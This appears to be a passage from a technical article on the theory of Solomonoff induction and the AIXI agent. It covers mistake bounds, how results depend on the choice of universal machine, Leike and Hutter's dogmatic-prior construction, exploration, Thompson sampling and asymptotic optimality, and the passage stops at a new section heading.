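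If Bob knew the items in advance, he could send his whole unit down one path, and the errors along it would add up to at most 1. But the items can be anything, so he has to cover many paths. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give him a strategy under which every path has fewer than i(i+1)2^i places with an error between 2^(−i) and twice that. The errors of this size can add up to about i(i+1), so summing over all i gives no finite bound. Their squares can add up to only about i(i+1)/2^i, and summing that over all i gives a finite bound.

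Bob's strategy is computable, so his probabilities form one of the semimeasures in the universal prior. By dominance, his guarantee also applies to the universal predictor, but each error may be multiplied by about 2^K, where K is the complexity of the rule. For a general rule with a program of k bits, the bound on the sum of squared errors is therefore about k⁴ × 2^(2k). Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether a polynomial bound is possible.

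For classifiers, a polynomial bound holds if the program runs within some fixed computable time limit. The sum of squared errors on the labels is then at most a constant times k³(log k)⁴. Ignoring the constants, this is about 2 billion for k = 100, compared with about 10^68 for the general bound.

The improvement comes from another halving argument. Bob can list all of the roughly 2^k classifiers because the time limit lets him stop any program that takes too long. He builds a first group by following the label that most of the classifiers give at each step. Any alternative left over has the support of at most half of them. He repeats this with what is left to build further groups, and k groups are enough to cover every classifier. Bob therefore divides his unit among k groups instead of 2^k classifiers, which is why k no longer appears in the exponent.

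### Rules with noise

Labels can also be noisy, as when a rule makes the next label 1 with probability 0.9. Whether the ordinary universal predictor ξ always learns such a rule is an open question. A direct proof would need ξ to dominate a hybrid predictor that uses the rule where it applies and ξ's probabilities everywhere else. The hybrid could gain an advantage only where the rule applies, and dominance would limit that advantage. But the hybrid depends on ratios of ξ, which can't be approximated from below, so it isn't generally one of the semimeasures that ξ dominates.

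*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) avoids this problem by changing the predictor. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the device. It may answer at random in borderline cases, where a fixed answer could lead to a contradiction. A universal predictor built with such an oracle also dominates the hybrid. For a rule of complexity K, the expected sum of its squared errors at the selected places is at most ½ K ln 2 plus a constant. For K = 20, the first term is about 7. If the rule has no noise, the same comparison also bounds the sum of the errors themselves by K ln 2 plus a constant. Kusum notes that these results don't settle the question for the ordinary predictor.

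### A prior that doesn't predict the items

A simpler solution for classification is to predict only the labels and not the items. An on-line semimeasure assigns probabilities to labels given the items. Its value stays the same when a new item arrives and splits between the possible labels when that item's label arrives. As with the ordinary universal prior, there is a lower-semicomputable on-line semimeasure that dominates all the others. AIXI's action-conditional prior has this form, with the agent's outputs as the conditions.

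Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that if a k-bit program computes the right labels, the errors of this prior satisfy

Σₙ (1 − pₙ) ≤ k ln 2 + O(1),

where pₙ is the probability of the right label for item n. The proof is the same as for a computable sequence, with the true classifier's weight of about 2^(−k) as the floor. The items don't reduce that weight, so they can be as complex as one likes, and even an adversary can choose them. The halving argument also works here, so the number of wrong guesses is at most about k.

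The plain prior does worse because each item reduces the weight of the true classifier. Suppose the classifier has weight 2^(−20) and is combined with a model that treats each one-bit item as a coin toss. After 30 items, the weight of this combination has fallen to 2^(−50), the same as that of a 50-bit program that prints exactly these items and labels, followed by a wrong label. In the on-line prior, the classifier keeps its full weight of 2^(−20), about a billion times that of a 50-bit program. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for the same classifier and items, the plain prior's total error can exceed any given number while the on-line prior's stays below a constant.

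This prior also handles noisy labels. Hutter's proof that AIXI's prior converges uses the agent's outputs only as conditions, so it still holds if the items to be labelled replace those outputs. The expected sum of squared errors is then bounded in terms of the complexity of the labelling rule alone.

The general theory of on-line semimeasures comes from "On-line probability, complexity and randomness", a 2008 paper by Alexey Chernov, Alexander Shen, Nikolay Vereshchagin and Vladimir Vovk. As Bauwens and Kuznetsov report, the paper established that a dominating on-line semimeasure exists. It also related this semimeasure to on-line complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes each label from the items seen up to that point. For n labels, this length equals the negative logarithm of the on-line probability up to a term of order log n.

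However, AIXI doesn't get the better guarantee when it has to classify. Its prior is conditional only on its own outputs, so it has to predict the items, which it receives as observations, along with the rewards. To get that guarantee, one has to replace AIXI's outputs with the items in the prior and show the true label after each guess, but the result is a predictor that uses the agent's kind of prior. An agent whose prior was conditional on both the items and its outputs would no longer have to model the items, but it would still have to infer from its rewards what the labels it didn't choose would have earned.

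## Do planning ahead and the choice of prior matter for a pure prediction task?

Changing the universal machine shifts the universal predictor's mistake bound on a noise-free sequence by at most a constant, but it can turn AIXI's finite number of mistakes into an infinite number. A theorem in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) implies that, on some universal machines, AIXI guesses 0 at every step of 010101…, and this can happen as soon as it plans two steps ahead.

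### The predictor on another machine

A universal machine V can run programs written for another machine U after reading an interpreter, the fixed translation program mentioned earlier. If the interpreter is c bits long, a string's complexity on V is at most c bits higher than on U. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of Lisp and Python, where a string's complexity in the two languages differs by at most a constant that is the same for every string.

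This only works if V accepts U's programs unchanged after the interpreter. The lecture notes mention a universal machine that takes programs in unary notation, where the number n is written as n symbols. A 20-bit program could then grow to about a million symbols, and no constant would bound the difference in length across all programs. The definition of a universal machine used for the universal prior excludes such machines.

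Suppose the sequence 1111… has a complexity of 10 bits on U, and the interpreter takes 300 bits. If we ignore the smaller constants, the predictor makes at most 10 mistakes with U's prior and at most 310 with V's.

The following V comes close to this limit. It reads 300 bits, runs the rest of its input as a program for U, and flips the kth output symbol whenever the kth of the 300 bits is a 1. On random input, 0 and 1 are then equally likely at each of the first 300 steps, whatever symbols came before. A predictor that breaks ties by guessing 0 gets the first 300 symbols of 1111… wrong. Leike and Hutter use the same trick on AIXI, but flip the agent's outputs. If the agent's lifetime is m steps, every policy then has the same expected reward, and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

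Whether 300 extra mistakes matter depends on the length of the sequence. Coin tossing gets half the symbols wrong on average, so a bound of 310 mistakes is better only for sequences longer than 620 symbols. Over a million symbols, 310 mistakes is an error rate of 0.03 per cent.

With a noisy source, the effect of the constant grows with the data, because K(μ) also appears under the square root in the bound on extra mistakes. For K(μ) = 100 and an informed predictor that makes 10,000 mistakes, the limit on extra mistakes was 1,736. Raising K(μ) to 400 increases the limit to 3,619. When the informed predictor makes a million mistakes, the two limits are 16,721 and 33,581. The gap between them is wider, but the limits have fallen to 1.7 and 3.4 per cent of the informed predictor's mistakes.

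*Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that the universal priors of any two machines stay within constant factors of each other on every string. Researchers therefore prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. One such theorem is that the universal predictor makes finitely many mistakes on any computable sequence.

### Attempts to choose a good machine

For short sequences, the predictor still depends heavily on the choice of universal machine. Rathmanner and Hutter note that for any short string and any continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation. They suggest putting existing knowledge before the string, in the extreme case all of science. The predictor then starts with a long sequence, so the choice of machine has little influence on its predictions.

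Ebtekar and colleagues suggest agreeing on one simple reference machine, chosen so that the machines used in their proofs have short codes on it. People could still write programs in their preferred languages and supply the interpreters as background information. The constants would then be small, and the exact choice of machine would hardly matter.

Another idea is to take a weighted average of the priors of all universal machines, as Young (2026) does in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*. But Young proves that every such average is the universal prior of a single machine, and that every universal prior is such an average for some choice of weights. Averaging therefore doesn't rule out any universal prior, however odd, and someone still has to choose the weights.

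Young's method lets the weights adapt to a collection of sequences from the same source. It multiplies each machine's weight by the probability that the machine's prior gives to the data. If the source starts with weight w, the total excess loss is less than log₂(1/w) bits, however many sequences there are. With a weight of 2^(−300), the average excess loss over 1,000 sequences is less than 0.3 bits per sequence.

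*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that two common defences of the theory can't be used together. Supporters answer worries about the choice of universal machine by noting that predictions converge in the long run, and worries about uncomputability by appealing to computable approximations. But no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the universal prior. The constant bound above therefore holds for the ideal predictor, but not automatically for a program that approximates it.

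### When planning ahead helps

The informed agent makes the same guesses whatever its horizon, because in its correct model of the task, no guess affects later rewards. AIXI's prior includes environments in which guesses do affect later rewards, so its horizon can change its guesses. Hutter's bound of about 2^K mistakes applies only to a horizon of one, and he left the question open for longer horizons.

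A longer horizon removes all the mistakes in the earlier example with three rivals. The true environment, with weight 0.22, always rewards a guess of 1. Each rival has weight 0.26 and rewards a guess of 0 at one step only. An agent with a horizon of one guesses 0 three times and is wrong each time. Now suppose that the agent counts the current reward and the next one, and that no rival gives a reward after its own step. At step 1, the two guesses are worth

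guess 1: 0.22 × 2 + 0.26 = 0.70

guess 0: 0.26 + 0.26 = 0.52.

If the agent guesses 1 and is in the real environment, it gets a reward now and another at the next step. If no reward comes, it can still guess 0 at step 2, which is rewarded if rival 2 is the true environment. Guessing 0 first gives it one chance of a reward under rival 1 and another under rival 2. It therefore guesses 1, receives the reward, and never makes a mistake. The same comparison holds with 1,048,575 rivals, so an agent with a horizon of two makes no mistakes there either.

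### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter show how planning ahead can do the opposite. Their theorem concerns a policy's value, which they scale to lie between 0 and 1 by dividing the discounted total reward by the largest total possible. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward counts for 10 per cent less with each step of delay.

The theorem applies to any computable policy π, any universal prior ξ for agents, and any threshold ε above zero. There is then another universal prior, ξ′, under which the output that π prescribes is the only optimal one, as long as the agent has followed π so far and the value of continuing with π is above ε according to ξ. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior because it makes the agent stick to π as if to an ideology.

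The construction uses one special environment, ν. While the agent follows π, ν gives every observation and reward the same probability as ξ does. From the agent's first departure onwards, ν gives a reward of 0 for ever, a state that Leike and Hutter call hell. The new prior is

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ.

Since ν is in the universal class, this only changes the environments' weights. Every environment keeps a positive weight, at least ε/2 times its old one, so ξ′ is still universal and dominance still holds.

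For ε = 0.01, the ratio of ν's weight to ξ's is 100 to 1. Evidence changes this ratio only if ν and ξ assign it different probabilities. As long as the agent follows π, both assign the same probability to every observation and reward, so the ratio is still 100 to 1 after a million steps. The agent could get evidence against ν only by departing from π.

Following π has the same value under ν and ξ, so its value under ξ′ is also above ε. Any other output has value 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value under ξ′ is at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099 here, which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows π and faces the same comparison at the next step.

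Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a second version of the proof. It pairs every environment with a twin, instead of using one special environment. Each twin behaves identically to the original as long as the agent follows π, but leads to hell once the agent deviates from π. This version also works for classes that don't contain the mixture ξ.

### Always guessing 0 on an alternating sequence

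Leike and Hutter apply the theorem to prediction with a policy that gets every third bit right. Under the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI predicts a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. The following calculation applies their theorem to 010101… with the policy "always guess 0", an example that isn't theirs.

In the true environment, this policy earns the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, …. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value when the next symbol is 0 is

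0.1 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.1/0.19 = 0.526.

When the next symbol is 1, the rewards come one step later, so the value is 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474. The policy's value in the true environment therefore never falls below 0.47.

However, the theorem's condition concerns the policy's value under ξ, which may be much lower at first because ξ also contains environments that never reward a guess of 0. Let w be the prior weight of the true environment in ξ. This environment is deterministic and predicts every reward correctly, so its share of the remaining weight never falls below w. Even if all the other environments gave no reward, the policy's value under ξ would be at least 0.47 × w. If the true environment takes 20 bits, w is 2^(−20), and this bound is about 4.5 × 10^(−7). We can therefore set ε to 2^(−22), or about 2.4 × 10^(−7), and the condition holds at every step.

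The agent then guesses 0 forever and is wrong half the time, even though it can infer every symbol from its rewards. After many steps, it can predict with near certainty that guessing 0 at the next even-numbered step will earn nothing. It guesses 0 anyway because it expects a reward one step later if it does, and almost certainly no further rewards if it doesn't.

The result doesn't depend on discounting. AIXI's original formula adds up all rewards until a final cycle m, and always guessing 0 earns at least a third of the maximum remaining reward while at least two steps remain. Since 2^(−22) is less than a third of 2^(−20), the same prior makes the agent guess 0 in every step except possibly the last, however large m is. A horizon that always covers only the current and next rewards is also long enough, because one of any two consecutive guesses of 0 is correct.

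So for horizons longer than one step, no finite mistake bound can hold on every universal machine, not even one like 2^K. Under this prior, AIXI also loses about half the available reward, which contradicts Hutter's expectation that its total reward comes close to the best possible whenever it can't influence the sequence. His expectation may still be true on other machines.

The reweighting is small. Each environment's weight falls by a factor of at most 2^23, as if its program had become up to 23 bits longer. The same change to the universal predictor's explanations would cause at most 23 more mistakes on a noise-free sequence. The predictor can't avoid evidence against a false explanation, because every explanation predicts the next symbol and the predictor sees that symbol whatever it guesses. The agent, however, gets no evidence that favors ξ over the special environment ν, because the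 two differ only about guesses the agent doesn't make.

### Why a horizon of one escapes

Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI does succeed in sequence prediction if its horizon is one, because an agent that considers only the next reward isn't deterred by losing all later ones. It doesn't depart from π immediately, though, because ν also gives a reward of 0 in the step when it departs.

When the agent has always guessed 0 and the next symbol is 1, ξ gives probability p₀ to a reward for guessing 0 and p₁ to a reward for guessing 1. Under ξ′, the first probability is still p₀, but the second shrinks to p₁ · ε/(1 + ε). The agent therefore guesses 1 once p₀ is less than about ε times p₁.

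The agent must eventually guess 1 at these steps. Guessing 0 never earns a reward there, so p₀ tends to zero by the convergence theorem. But p₁ never falls below w, because the true environment rewards a guess of 1. Once p₀ falls below w, the agent guesses 1 and receives a reward that is impossible under ν, which removes ν from the prior.

The wait could be very long. Under ξ′ the true environment has a weight of at least 2^(−43), so Hutter's argument limits the number of mistakes to about 9 trillion. That limit is finite, whereas an agent with a horizon of two under the same prior never stops making mistakes.

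### Does a natural machine behave like this?

One could object that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that we should regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, and they hope these examples will help in the search for a natural one. But "natural" is difficult to define, and Hutter listed this among the theory's open problems in 2009.

Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to measure how natural each universal machine is. He considered a random process that moves from one machine to another, with probabilities that depend on the length of the interpreter between them. Stable long-run probabilities could have served as the measure, but Müller showed that no such stable distribution exists.

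One could instead require short interpreters, in both directions, between the chosen machine and some reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that one then has to choose the reference machine. The limit on interpreter length would also have to be very strict to exclude the dogmatic prior in the 010101… example. The old machine's programs need only about 23 extra bits on the dogmatic machine. In the other direction, the interpreter has to describe the old machine, the policy "always guess 0" and ε = 2^(−22), and the last two have short descriptions.

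There is some reason to expect ordinary machines to do better. Any universal prior contains environments that punish the agent for ever after it first departs from "always guess 0", but it also contains environments with programs of about the same length that reward the agent for ever after that departure. On a machine that wasn't built to favour either kind, the two might roughly cancel out. This argument is not a proof, but Leike and Hutter's theorem doesn't show that ordinary machines fail.

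*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their inputs. These agents still start from a universal prior, which favours simple programs, so someone has to choose a machine on which to measure simplicity.

### Exploration and restricted priors

If the agent in the example guessed 1 even once, it would have departed from "always guess 0". ν would then give every further output a value of 0, so only ξ would affect the agent's choices. The guess would be one mistake if the next symbol was 0, but if the symbol was 1, the agent would earn a reward and eliminate ν immediately.

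An agent could therefore make some guesses just to learn from them. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, adds periods of exploration to AIXI's planning. If its horizon grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average gap between its value and the best possible value tends to zero for any choice of machine. On a noise-free sequence with a discount factor of 0.9, a guess that is certain to be wrong at the current step lowers the value by at least 0.1, so BayesExp's mistake rate also tends to zero.

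In a prediction task, exploration causes unnecessary mistakes, which may continue indefinitely at a falling rate. Exploration can do more harm in other environments, and Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent that doesn't know it is only predicting can't restrict such exploration to harmless guesses.

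Planning further ahead can remove the need for extra exploration, but only in a narrower class of environments. Leike's thesis discusses environments with finitely many states in which the agent can always get back to any state, so permanent hell is impossible. If the horizon keeps growing, exploring the whole environment takes up a shrinking share of the horizon, and an agent that maximises expected reward eventually does as well as possible. If the horizon is bounded, a dogmatic prior can still keep the agent from exploring enough.

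For pure prediction, the most direct solution is to limit the prior to passive environments. AIXI then guesses like the universal predictor. This prior excludes ν because ν's rewards depend on earlier guesses. On a noise-free sequence, changing the machine again adds at most a constant to the mistake bound. But someone must still know in advance that the task is prediction, and if that assumption is wrong, no evidence can correct it.

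## What does the agent solve that the predictor cannot, and which guarantees are lost?

An agent that plans ahead can accept a worse result now to learn something that improves later results. The universal predictor can't do this, because its rule minimises only the next expected loss. But when actions have lasting effects, one wrong action can eliminate all future reward, so no bound like the predictor's can hold for AIXI in general. The remaining guarantees are weaker, and one of them holds for every agent, including bad ones.

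### Searching for the lowest value

Hutter uses the search for the lowest value of an unknown function f to show where the one-step rule fails. The function takes the input 0 or 1 and returns 1, 2, 3 or 4. This gives 16 possible functions, which are assumed to be equally likely. In each step the agent tries an input and sees its value. Its goal is to minimize the sum of these values.

At the start, both inputs have an expected value of 2.5. Suppose the agent tries 0 and gets a 2. Input 1 still has an expected value of 2.5, so an agent that minimises the next expected value tries 0 again. It gets another 2, learns nothing new, and so repeats the same input for ever.

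An agent with n steps left should instead compare whole plans. Repeating input 0 gives a total loss of 2n. Trying input 1 gives an expected loss of 2.5 in this step, but the agent then knows both values and can use the input with the lower one. The lower value is 1 with probability ¼ and 2 otherwise, so the expected loss in each of the other n − 1 steps is 1.75. The expected total is 2.5 + 1.75(n − 1).

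| Steps left | Cost of repeating input 0 | Expected cost of trying input 1 now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.75 |
| 10 | 20 | 18.25 |

The two plans do equally well over three steps. With four or more, the agent should try the other input immediately, because waiting leaves fewer steps to use what it learns.

In the long run, the one-step rule does badly on only one of the 16 functions, the one with f(0) = 2 and f(1) = 1. If the first value is 1, there is nothing to gain from input 1. If it is 3 or 4, input 1 has the lower expected value, so the rule tries it. But on the function where it does badly, the rule keeps choosing input 0 and gets a value 1 above the minimum in every later step, so its total excess loss grows without limit.

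Here, the information the agent receives depends on which input it tries, whereas in prediction it doesn't depend on the agent's guess. Repeating input 0 gives no information, while trying input 1 gives 2 bits. If the environment showed both values after each trial, the one-step rule would be optimal again.

When to try input 1 also depends on the goal. If only the last value counts, the agent should try it whenever at least two steps are left. If only the lowest value found counts, the agent should try it even in the last step. Hutter distinguishes these goals and mostly studies the sum of the values.

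Hutter's practical examples include finding the cheapest way to build a car, a molecule that tastes of strawberry, and paintings that a particular person likes, which can only be evaluated by showing them to that person. For an unknown f, he replaces the 16 equal weights with a universal prior over functions. He proves that the resulting agent tries every input if the number of inputs is finite and the horizon is long enough. There is no theorem about how good its choices are along the way. He expects AIXI to do about as well as this agent, since it only has to learn that the task is to minimise a function.

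Games also need planning because the reward may come only at the end. Hutter shows that if the opponent plays perfectly and the horizon covers at least a whole game, the informed agent also plays perfectly. For AIXI, he argues only informally that it would first learn to avoid illegal moves, then to put off defeat, and would eventually win some games by luck and learn the goal from them. Against a weak opponent, AIXI could also learn to exploit the opponent's errors, which perfect play in the usual sense does not take into account.

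### When looking further ahead does harm

An agent that plans needs a horizon, and an unlimited one can make even an agent that knows its environment fail. In another of Hutter's examples, an agent that works for √l days in a row can then take l days of holiday. Each day of holiday earns a reward of 1, and work earns nothing. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then rest for 100, which earns 100. Alternating two days of work with four days of holiday would earn only about 73.

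The longer the agent's lifetime, the longer it should work before taking a holiday. If the lifetime has no end, working one more day is always better, so the agent never takes a holiday and its total reward is zero. Hutter suspects that AIXI would fail in the same way, because it would learn the rule and then act like the informed agent.

In a prediction task, the informed agent makes the same guesses with any horizon, so the choice of horizon doesn't matter. Hutter wasn't sure whether that choice was a minor detail for AIXI or a central question.

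### One action that decides everything

Exploration assumes that the agent can recover from a bad trial. Hutter's simplest example where it cannot has two environments. In the first, the agent receives a reward of 1 in every step if its first output is 0, and never receives a reward if its first output is 1. In the second, the roles of 0 and 1 are reversed. Later outputs have no effect in either environment.

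The informed agent collects m rewards in m steps. If an agent doesn't know which of the two environments it is in, whatever first output it chooses will earn it nothing in one of them. Choosing by coin toss would give it m/2 on average in each, and no policy can guarantee a higher average.

A predictor with two candidate sequences, 0000… and 1111…, faces the same uncertainty as the agent. Its first guess may be wrong, but it then knows the sequence and makes no more mistakes. The agent also knows the truth after one step, but by then it can no longer use that knowledge. If the loss bound from *Optimality* applied to the agent, it would limit the extra loss to 2 ln 2, or about 1.4, with equal prior weights and no noise. An agent that starts with the wrong output instead loses 1,000 over 1,000 steps.

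The example also shows why no bound on lost reward can depend on K alone. Both environments have very short programs whose length doesn't depend on m. If a formula in K limited the lost reward to 500 in both environments, it would be wrong for m = 2,000, where every policy loses at least 1,000 on average in one of them. The same argument rules out every other finite limit, including 2^K. Hutter adds that in noisy environments, a bound can't depend only on K(μ) and the informed agent's performance either.

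The subtraction argument that gave AIXI its bound of 2^K mistakes doesn't apply here, because it relied on the fact that the true program would have rewarded the other guess in the same step. After a wrong first output, no output earns a reward, so the agent can go unrewarded forever without any explanation losing weight.

Hutter also considers counting wrong decisions instead of lost reward, by comparing each of AIXI's outputs with what the informed agent would do after the same history. The fatal first output then counts as one wrong decision instead of m lost rewards. He finds this fairer because the agent had no information on which to base that choice. He claims, without proof, that the share of wrong decisions tends to zero in every environment that matters, but allows that strange environments might be exceptions.

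### Classes in which some policy does well

If no policy can do well in both of the environments above, AIXI's failure to do so is not a defect. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) therefore studies what an agent achieves where success is possible. The agent's prior gives positive weight to every environment in some class, and the agent maximises its expected reward under that prior. A policy is self-optimising for the class if, in every environment in the class, its average reward per step approaches the informed agent's as the horizon grows.

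Hutter proves that if any self-optimising policy exists for a class, the mixture agent is self-optimising too. Write D_ν for the reward that the mixture agent loses in environment ν, compared with the informed agent, and D′_ν for the loss of some other policy. Then

w_μ · D_μ ≤ Σ w_ν · D_ν ≤ Σ w_ν · D′_ν,

where both sums run over all environments in the class. The first step holds because no loss is negative. The second holds because the mixture agent has the lowest weighted average loss of all policies. If the other policy loses at most D in every environment, the mixture agent therefore loses at most D/w_μ in the true one.

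With universal weights, 1/w_μ is about 2^K, which is about a million for K = 20. This bound contains 1/w_μ itself, whereas the predictor's bounds contain only its natural logarithm, which is 13.9 for the same K.

Hutter's main application is to ergodic Markov decision processes. These environments have a finite number of states, the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and some policy visits every state again and again. For a horizon of m steps, he describes a policy that acts at random for about m^(2/3) steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the best plan for those estimates. The random phase is a fraction of about m^(−1/3) of all steps, and errors in the estimates add a loss of about m^(−1/3) per step. The average loss per step is therefore at most a constant times m^(−1/3).

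If that constant is 1, the random-start policy has an average loss of at most 0.01 after a million steps. For a mixture agent that gives the true environment a weight of 2^(−20), the theorem guarantees the same bound only after about 10^24 steps. The mixture agent may do much better than the guarantee, but the proof doesn't show it.

Hutter lists other classes of environments that have self-optimising policies, including repeated games, classification, sequence prediction and bandits (repeated choices among slot machines with unknown odds). His theorem also covers discounted rewards, but for ergodic environments the effective horizon has to keep growing. Weighting the reward in step k by 1/k² meets this condition, since at step 1,000 about half of the remaining weight belongs to rewards after step 2,000. A constant discount factor such as 0.9 does not meet it, because the effective horizon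 stays the same length.

AIXI's class contains every computable environment, including the two in which the first output determines all later rewards. No policy is self-optimising for that class, so the theorem gives no guarantee for AIXI in general.

### Pareto optimality

In the same paper, Hutter proves that AIXI, like the universal predictor, is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy earns at least as much in every environment and more in at least one. The proof is the same as for the predictor.

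Thirteen years later, Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival does better than a policy π in some environment, there must be a first history after which the two act differently. Take an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action matches π's, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival earns less than π there, so it isn't at least as good as π in every environment.

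This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to contain one finite history and one action. An agent that always outputs 0 is therefore Pareto-optimal, and so is one that tries to minimize its reward.

A similar construction works for predictors. Suppose the sequence follows the guesses of one of two deterministic predictors from their first disagreement on, for as long as we count mistakes. That predictor makes fewer mistakes on this sequence, so the other can't be at least as good on every sequence. Pareto optimality is therefore a weak guarantee for predictors too, but the universal predictor also has mistake bounds.

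Hutter's stronger version, balanced Pareto optimality, weighs gains in some environments against losses in others. AIXI meets this criterion because it maximises the weighted average reward over all computable environments. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this average as a measure of intelligence, and AIXI gets the highest score if the measure and the agent use the same universal machine.

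Leike and Hutter show how much the score depends on that condition. In their example environment, AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. A universal prior can give this environment a weight of 99 per cent and share the remaining 1 per cent among all computable environments. If we measure intelligence with this new prior but leave AIXI's own prior unchanged, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. The change reduces no environment's weight by more than a factor of 100, which is equivalent to adding fewer than 7 bits to the length of its program.

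Hutter had also suggested a way to defend AIXI without such theorems. In a bandit problem with a uniform prior over the odds, statisticians widely regard the policy with the highest expected reward as optimal by construction. One could regard AIXI the same way, with a prior based on program length instead of a uniform one. Comparing AIXI with the informed agent would then measure how much harder the task is when the environment is unknown. This defence is reasonable if one accepts the prior, but Leike and Hutter's results show how much it depends on the prior chosen.

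### Becoming optimal in the long run

A less strict requirement is asymptotic optimality. It requires that, as the number of steps grows, the value of the agent's policy approach the best possible value from that point on, given the agent's own history. An agent whose first output lost all future reward still meets this requirement, because nothing it could do now would earn more.

AIXI fails even this test. Leike and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau showed, in papers from 2010 and 2013, that AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The 2010 result rules out even weak asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the gap averaged over time tend to zero. Leike and Hutter explain that an agent that discounts future rewards has to start using what it knows as soon as possible, so it may never explore enough to correct a false belief.

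The function with inputs 0 and 1 shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent has seen f(0) = 2 and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. On average, trying input 1 gives a value 0.5 higher now but lowers the value by 0.25 in every later step. The later reductions add up to 0.25 × γ/(1 − γ), which is more than 0.5 only if γ is above 2/3. An agent with γ = 0.6 therefore never tries input 1. If f(1) is 1, the values it gets stay 1 too high forever, although a single trial would have corrected this.

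A higher γ only moves the threshold. With γ = 0.99, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 1 in every later step is worth 0.099, so the agent won't accept a one-off loss of 0.1 for it. This is the right choice under the agent's prior, but in the rare case where the saving exists, the agent never finds it.

### Thompson sampling

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study an agent that has the same kind of prior but explores more. It uses Thompson sampling, a method originally developed for bandits in 1933. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights, and acts as if that environment were the true one. After a while it draws again, using weights updated on what it has seen since.

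The agent waits one effective horizon between draws, which is long enough to include nearly all of the discounted reward. With γ = 0.9, for example, 44 steps include 99 per cent of it. The agent follows one plan for that long because some discoveries require many coordinated actions.

In the function example, after f(0) = 2, the four possible values of f(1) have equal weights. One draw in four picks f(1) = 1, and the agent then tries input 1. If the true value is 1, the agent finds this out after four draws on average, whatever the discount factor. The dogmatic prior can't keep such an agent obedient for ever either, because with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the environment that punishes disobedience, about one draw in 101 picks another environment.

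Leike and colleagues prove that for every environment in a countable class, the expected gap between this policy's value and the best possible value tends to zero. They call this asymptotic optimality in mean. It implies that the probability of the gap exceeding any fixed positive size also tends to zero, but not that the gap itself tends to zero in almost every run. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

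The proof fills a gap that the convergence theorem leaves for AIXI. As an agent gathers evidence, the environments that keep substantial weight come to give similar predictions about the results of its actual behaviour. AIXI follows only one course of action, so the predictions may still differ for others. The sampling agent keeps drawing each of these environments with some positive probability and then following its best plan, so the predictions must also become similar for each environment's best plan, including the best plan for the true environment. They would differ if the drawn environment predicted much more reward than the true one delivers, or if the true one offered much more than the agent is getting.

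An asymptotically optimal agent can still make disastrous mistakes. In the two-environment example with equal weights, Thompson sampling picks the wrong first output half the time, and after that mistake it earns nothing. Leike and Hutter note that an agent can even become weakly asymptotically optimal by entering a trap where rewards are low and the best remaining policy is simple.

A stricter measure is regret, the total expected reward an agent loses compared with the best informed policy. Leike and colleagues prove that the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than the number of steps if the discounting meets certain conditions and the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that they need to assume recovery is possible because no agent can guarantee such slow growth in an environment with inescapable traps.

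AIXI has the highest expected reward under its prior, so Thompson sampling, which explores more, can at best equal it on that average. However, Thompson sampling behaves better in the long run in environments with low prior probability.

### Which guarantees does AIXI inherit?

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use AIXI as a theoretical upper limit for machine intelligence. They write that it "inherits the optimality guarantees from Solomonoff Induction", which they describe as the lowest cumulative prediction error and the fewest prediction mistakes, averaged over all computable environments. They also acknowledge that AIXI doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment.

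The convergence theorem bounds the expected sum of squared errors in AIXI's beliefs along its actual history. Leike and Hutter add that the value AIXI expects from its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy.

A limit on prediction error doesn't guarantee that the agent earns reward. In the two-environment example with equal weights, the agent gives each possible first reward a probability of ½. The squared errors add up to 0.5 in the first step and are zero afterwards, so their total is within the limit of ln 2, or about 0.69. Yet if the agent's first output is wrong, every later reward is 0, even though the agent predicts each one perfectly.

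When the task is to predict a sequence, "prediction mistakes" can also mean either wrong forecasts of the next reward or wrong guesses of the next symbol. AIXI may forecast its reward correctly and still guess the wrong symbol, as it does on 010101… under the dogmatic prior. Its reward forecasts then satisfy the inherited bound, but the number of wrong guesses exceeds the predictor's bound on mistakes.

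The averages that Genewein and colleagues mention are correct for both methods, because each is defined as the best choice under its own prior. For the predictor, a good average implies a bound on extra mistakes in a single environment, which depends on K and on how noisy the source is. For AIXI, it implies only that its loss there is at most about 2^K times another policy's worst loss, and in the class of all computable environments, every policy's worst loss grows in proportion to the number of steps.

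## What happens when a prediction changes what it predicts?

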